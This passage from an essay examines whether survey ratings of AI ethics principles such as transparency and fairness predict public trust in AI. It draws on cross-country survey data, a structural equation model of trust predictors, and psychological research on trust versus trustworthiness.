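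The Indifferent's share may be higher than 24%. The researchers excluded another 104 people who gave all eight versions the same rating, because identical ratings show no preference. Including them would raise the share to 31%, although some were probably careless. Both figures are far above the 3% who rated the principles as low in importance in the 2022 survey. This gap suggests that many people who would call a principle important might hardly react to seeing it applied, but it doesn't measure how much people exaggerate, because the two studies asked different things about different systems.

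In *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI*, König, Wurster and Siewert (2021) report a choice experiment on personal AI assistants with more than 1,000 people in Germany. Respondents hardly cared about energy efficiency. They valued explanations, but a minor cost cancelled the benefit. König and colleagues conclude that consumer demand is unlikely to bring about explainable and sustainable AI, and that regulation is necessary.

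This is a problem for a company that hopes to recover the cost of explanations from its customers. It is less of a problem for the claim that explanations earn trust, because someone who refuses to pay for an explanation may think the company should provide one anyway.

### High ratings with and without trust

The 2022 survey measured both trust in AI and the importance of the principles. The table shows the percentage of people willing to trust AI and the percentage who gave the principles high ratings for importance.

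| Country | Willing to trust AI, 2022 (%) | High importance, 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 75 | 80 |
| China | 67 | 70 |
| Japan | 23 | 57 |
| Finland | 16 | 74 |

Finns rated the principles slightly higher than the Chinese did, but the share of people willing to trust AI was less than a quarter as large in Finland as in China. Valuing the principles is not enough to make a country's people trust AI.

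The blueprint could still be right. Finns and Indians may both want these protections, but Finns may doubt that they have them while Indians believe they do. This would fit the 2022 figures from Gillespie and colleagues on whether people agreed that current rules were adequate. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 5.5 in India and 5.4 in China, against 3.6 in Finland and 3.3 in Japan. If so, trust in Finland might well rise once organisations visibly followed the principles, but a comparison between countries can't show whether it would.

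These four countries may also make the link between importance and trust look weaker than it is. The 2025 study has no ratings of principles, but it gives each country's average willingness to rely on AI and average rating of the importance of safeguards. Across the 17 countries surveyed in both years, these two averages, from 2024, have a correlation of about 0.7 (1 would be perfect). India is high on both and Japan is low on both, while Finland is the main exception. Some of this correlation may again come from how people use rating scales.

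A pattern among countries may not hold among individuals within them. In the German tax study, the Ethically Concerned scored 6.05 out of 10 for trust in AI, while the Indifferent scored 5.57. The gap is small, but it doesn't support the idea that people demand high standards mainly because they distrust AI.

### Trust between 2022 and 2024

In the 2025 study, 46% of people across 47 countries were willing to trust AI. The figure was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones, and it ranged from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland. People were more willing to trust AI in healthcare (52%) than in human resources (42%).

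Gillespie and colleagues report that average willingness to rely on AI in the 17 countries in both surveys fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale. The share of people willing to rely on it fell from 52% to 43%, with decreases in 12 countries. The share who saw AI systems as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%.

On the questions that the team repeated, average reliance on AI fell in India, China and Japan and stayed at 3.4 in Finland. The headline trust percentages in the two reports give the wrong impression because they rose in all four countries, from 75% to 76% in India, 67% to 68% in China, 23% to 28% in Japan and 16% to 25% in Finland. Those percentages also cover willingness to share information with AI, and the use cases changed between surveys. This can make a big difference. The 2023 report put trust in Japan at 23%, while the later comparison shows 43% of Japanese people willing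 to rely on AI in the same year.

Trust fell after a survey in which nearly everyone had endorsed the principles, and while people were rating safeguards as more important. The two changes did not match closely across countries. The importance score rose by 0.5 in Canada, the United Kingdom and Finland, but reliance fell by 0.4 in Canada and the United Kingdom and did not fall in Finland.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trust in AI has fallen because people have used it more and seen its limitations. The fall is not good evidence against the blueprint, because organisations may have neglected its principles, in which case its supporters would expect trust to fall.

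### What predicts trust in the 2025 model

Gillespie and colleagues used structural equation modelling to find out which attitudes are related to trust. This method combines answers to related questions into broader measures, then estimates several relationships between those measures at once. The model has four predictors of trust. Each has a number (B) that measures how strongly it is related to trust after accounting for the other three.

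| Predictor | What it covers | B |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Confidence in organisations that develop and use AI, and belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient | 0.62 |
| Motivational | Expected benefits of AI | 0.23 |
| Knowledge | Understanding of AI, ability to use it and training | 0.11 |
| Uncertainty | Concern about risks | −0.08 |

The institutional predictor has by far the strongest link with trust (0.62). It also has the strongest overall link with acceptance of AI, meaning how far people approve of its use, at about 0.44 compared with 0.32 for expected benefits. The 0.44 combines a direct link of 0.17 with an indirect link through trust of about 0.27, which is 0.62 multiplied by the link between trust and acceptance (0.43).

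The model does not include ratings of the principles. The closest predictor, the institutional one, measures whether people think existing safeguards are good enough, not whether they want safeguards, and the two can go in opposite directions. People with high incomes were about twice as likely to trust AI as people with low incomes. High earners were also more likely to think current regulation was sufficient (69%, compared with 28% of low earners), but only 54% of them thought AI needed regulation, compared with 72% to 75% in the other income groups.

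The model gives the blueprint some indirect support. If people who believe somebody has AI under control trust it more, an organisation that convinces people of this might gain trust. Gillespie and colleagues also report that the model holds in workplaces, where the institutional predictor covers an employer's governance, strategy and training. Employees who think their employer handles AI responsibly tend to trust AI more at work.

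But the team warns that its models "do not infer causality", even though the same report calls the predictors "drivers" and describes their "influence" on trust. Trust could easily influence the predictors instead. Someone who already feels comfortable with AI may assume that the law regulates it adequately, especially as most respondents knew of no laws that apply to it. Confidence that companies will use AI in the public interest is also close in meaning to trust in AI. This overlap may be one reason the model accounts for 79% of the differences in trust between people, a high figure for a survey of attitudes.

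An experiment would be a better test of whether a principle earns trust. The team already assigns respondents at random to read about different uses of AI. It could tell only half of those who read about a hiring system that its developers keep an audit trail, then compare how willing the two groups are to rely on the system.

### Trustworthy systems that people don't trust

The distinction between trust and trustworthiness raises a more basic objection to the blueprint, one that better surveys would not remove. In their review of the psychology of trust in AI, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers can make a system safe and reliable but can't program anyone to trust it. People judge a system from limited cues, some of them irrelevant.

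Transparency is a useful test case because researchers have studied its effects directly. Most people rated it highly in 2022, but Everett and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether making AI easier to interpret increases trust. In some of the studies that Kieslich and colleagues cite, openness about an algorithm helped to build trust, while in others too much information confused users. In one, transparency predicted trust in algorithms better than fairness or accountability did, but in a related study fairness had the largest effect on users' satisfaction. How much a principle matters can therefore depend on whether a company is trying to increase trust or satisfaction.

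People's stated trust in AI also doesn't always match their behaviour. Everett and colleagues mention a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI less than human advisers on moral questions, but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. Similarly, in the 2025 survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% of people regularly used AI, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Among employees who never intentionally used AI at work, 58% said it was not useful or necessary for their job, and 12% said they didn't trust it. An organisation that follows the principles to get more people to use its AI may therefore be addressing distrust when the bigger obstacle is that people see no need for AI.

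Everett and colleagues still think that building trustworthy systems is likely to increase trust. The principles may matter even more for keeping trust, because people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, especially on easy tasks. Kieslich and colleagues recall the public outrage in the United Kingdom over an automated system for grading school students. People may take a fair grade for granted and react only when a system fails to give one. If so, a high rating for fairness would be much better evidence that unfair systems could destroy trust than that fair ones would create it.

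The objection also affects the goal of earning trust. If people respond to impressions, a company could gain trust by advertising an ethics policy it never applies, and its customers would be worse off for trusting it. Better evidence on what raises trust would help such a company as much as an honest one.

The best defence of the surveys is that even if the ratings don't predict trust, they can still record what people think they are owed. A patient may believe that a hospital should protect her data, whether or not this makes her more willing to accept a diagnosis from its AI system. If hospitals found that data protection had no effect on trust, they would still have a duty to provide it. Kieslich and colleagues make the related argument that developers and governments should find out what people want from AI, since they say they want it to serve people.

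This defence is convincing, but it changes what the 97% can be used to show. As a record of what people expect, the figure supports setting and enforcing standards, even where customers won't pay for them, but it doesn't show that a company meeting those standards would earn trust. The defence also relies on a somewhat loose reading of the question, because respondents rated what matters for their trust, not what organisations owe them. And it doesn't help when two principles conflict. For a company testing its hiring system for bias, the ratings show that the public wants both privacy and fairness, but not how much of one people would give up for the other.
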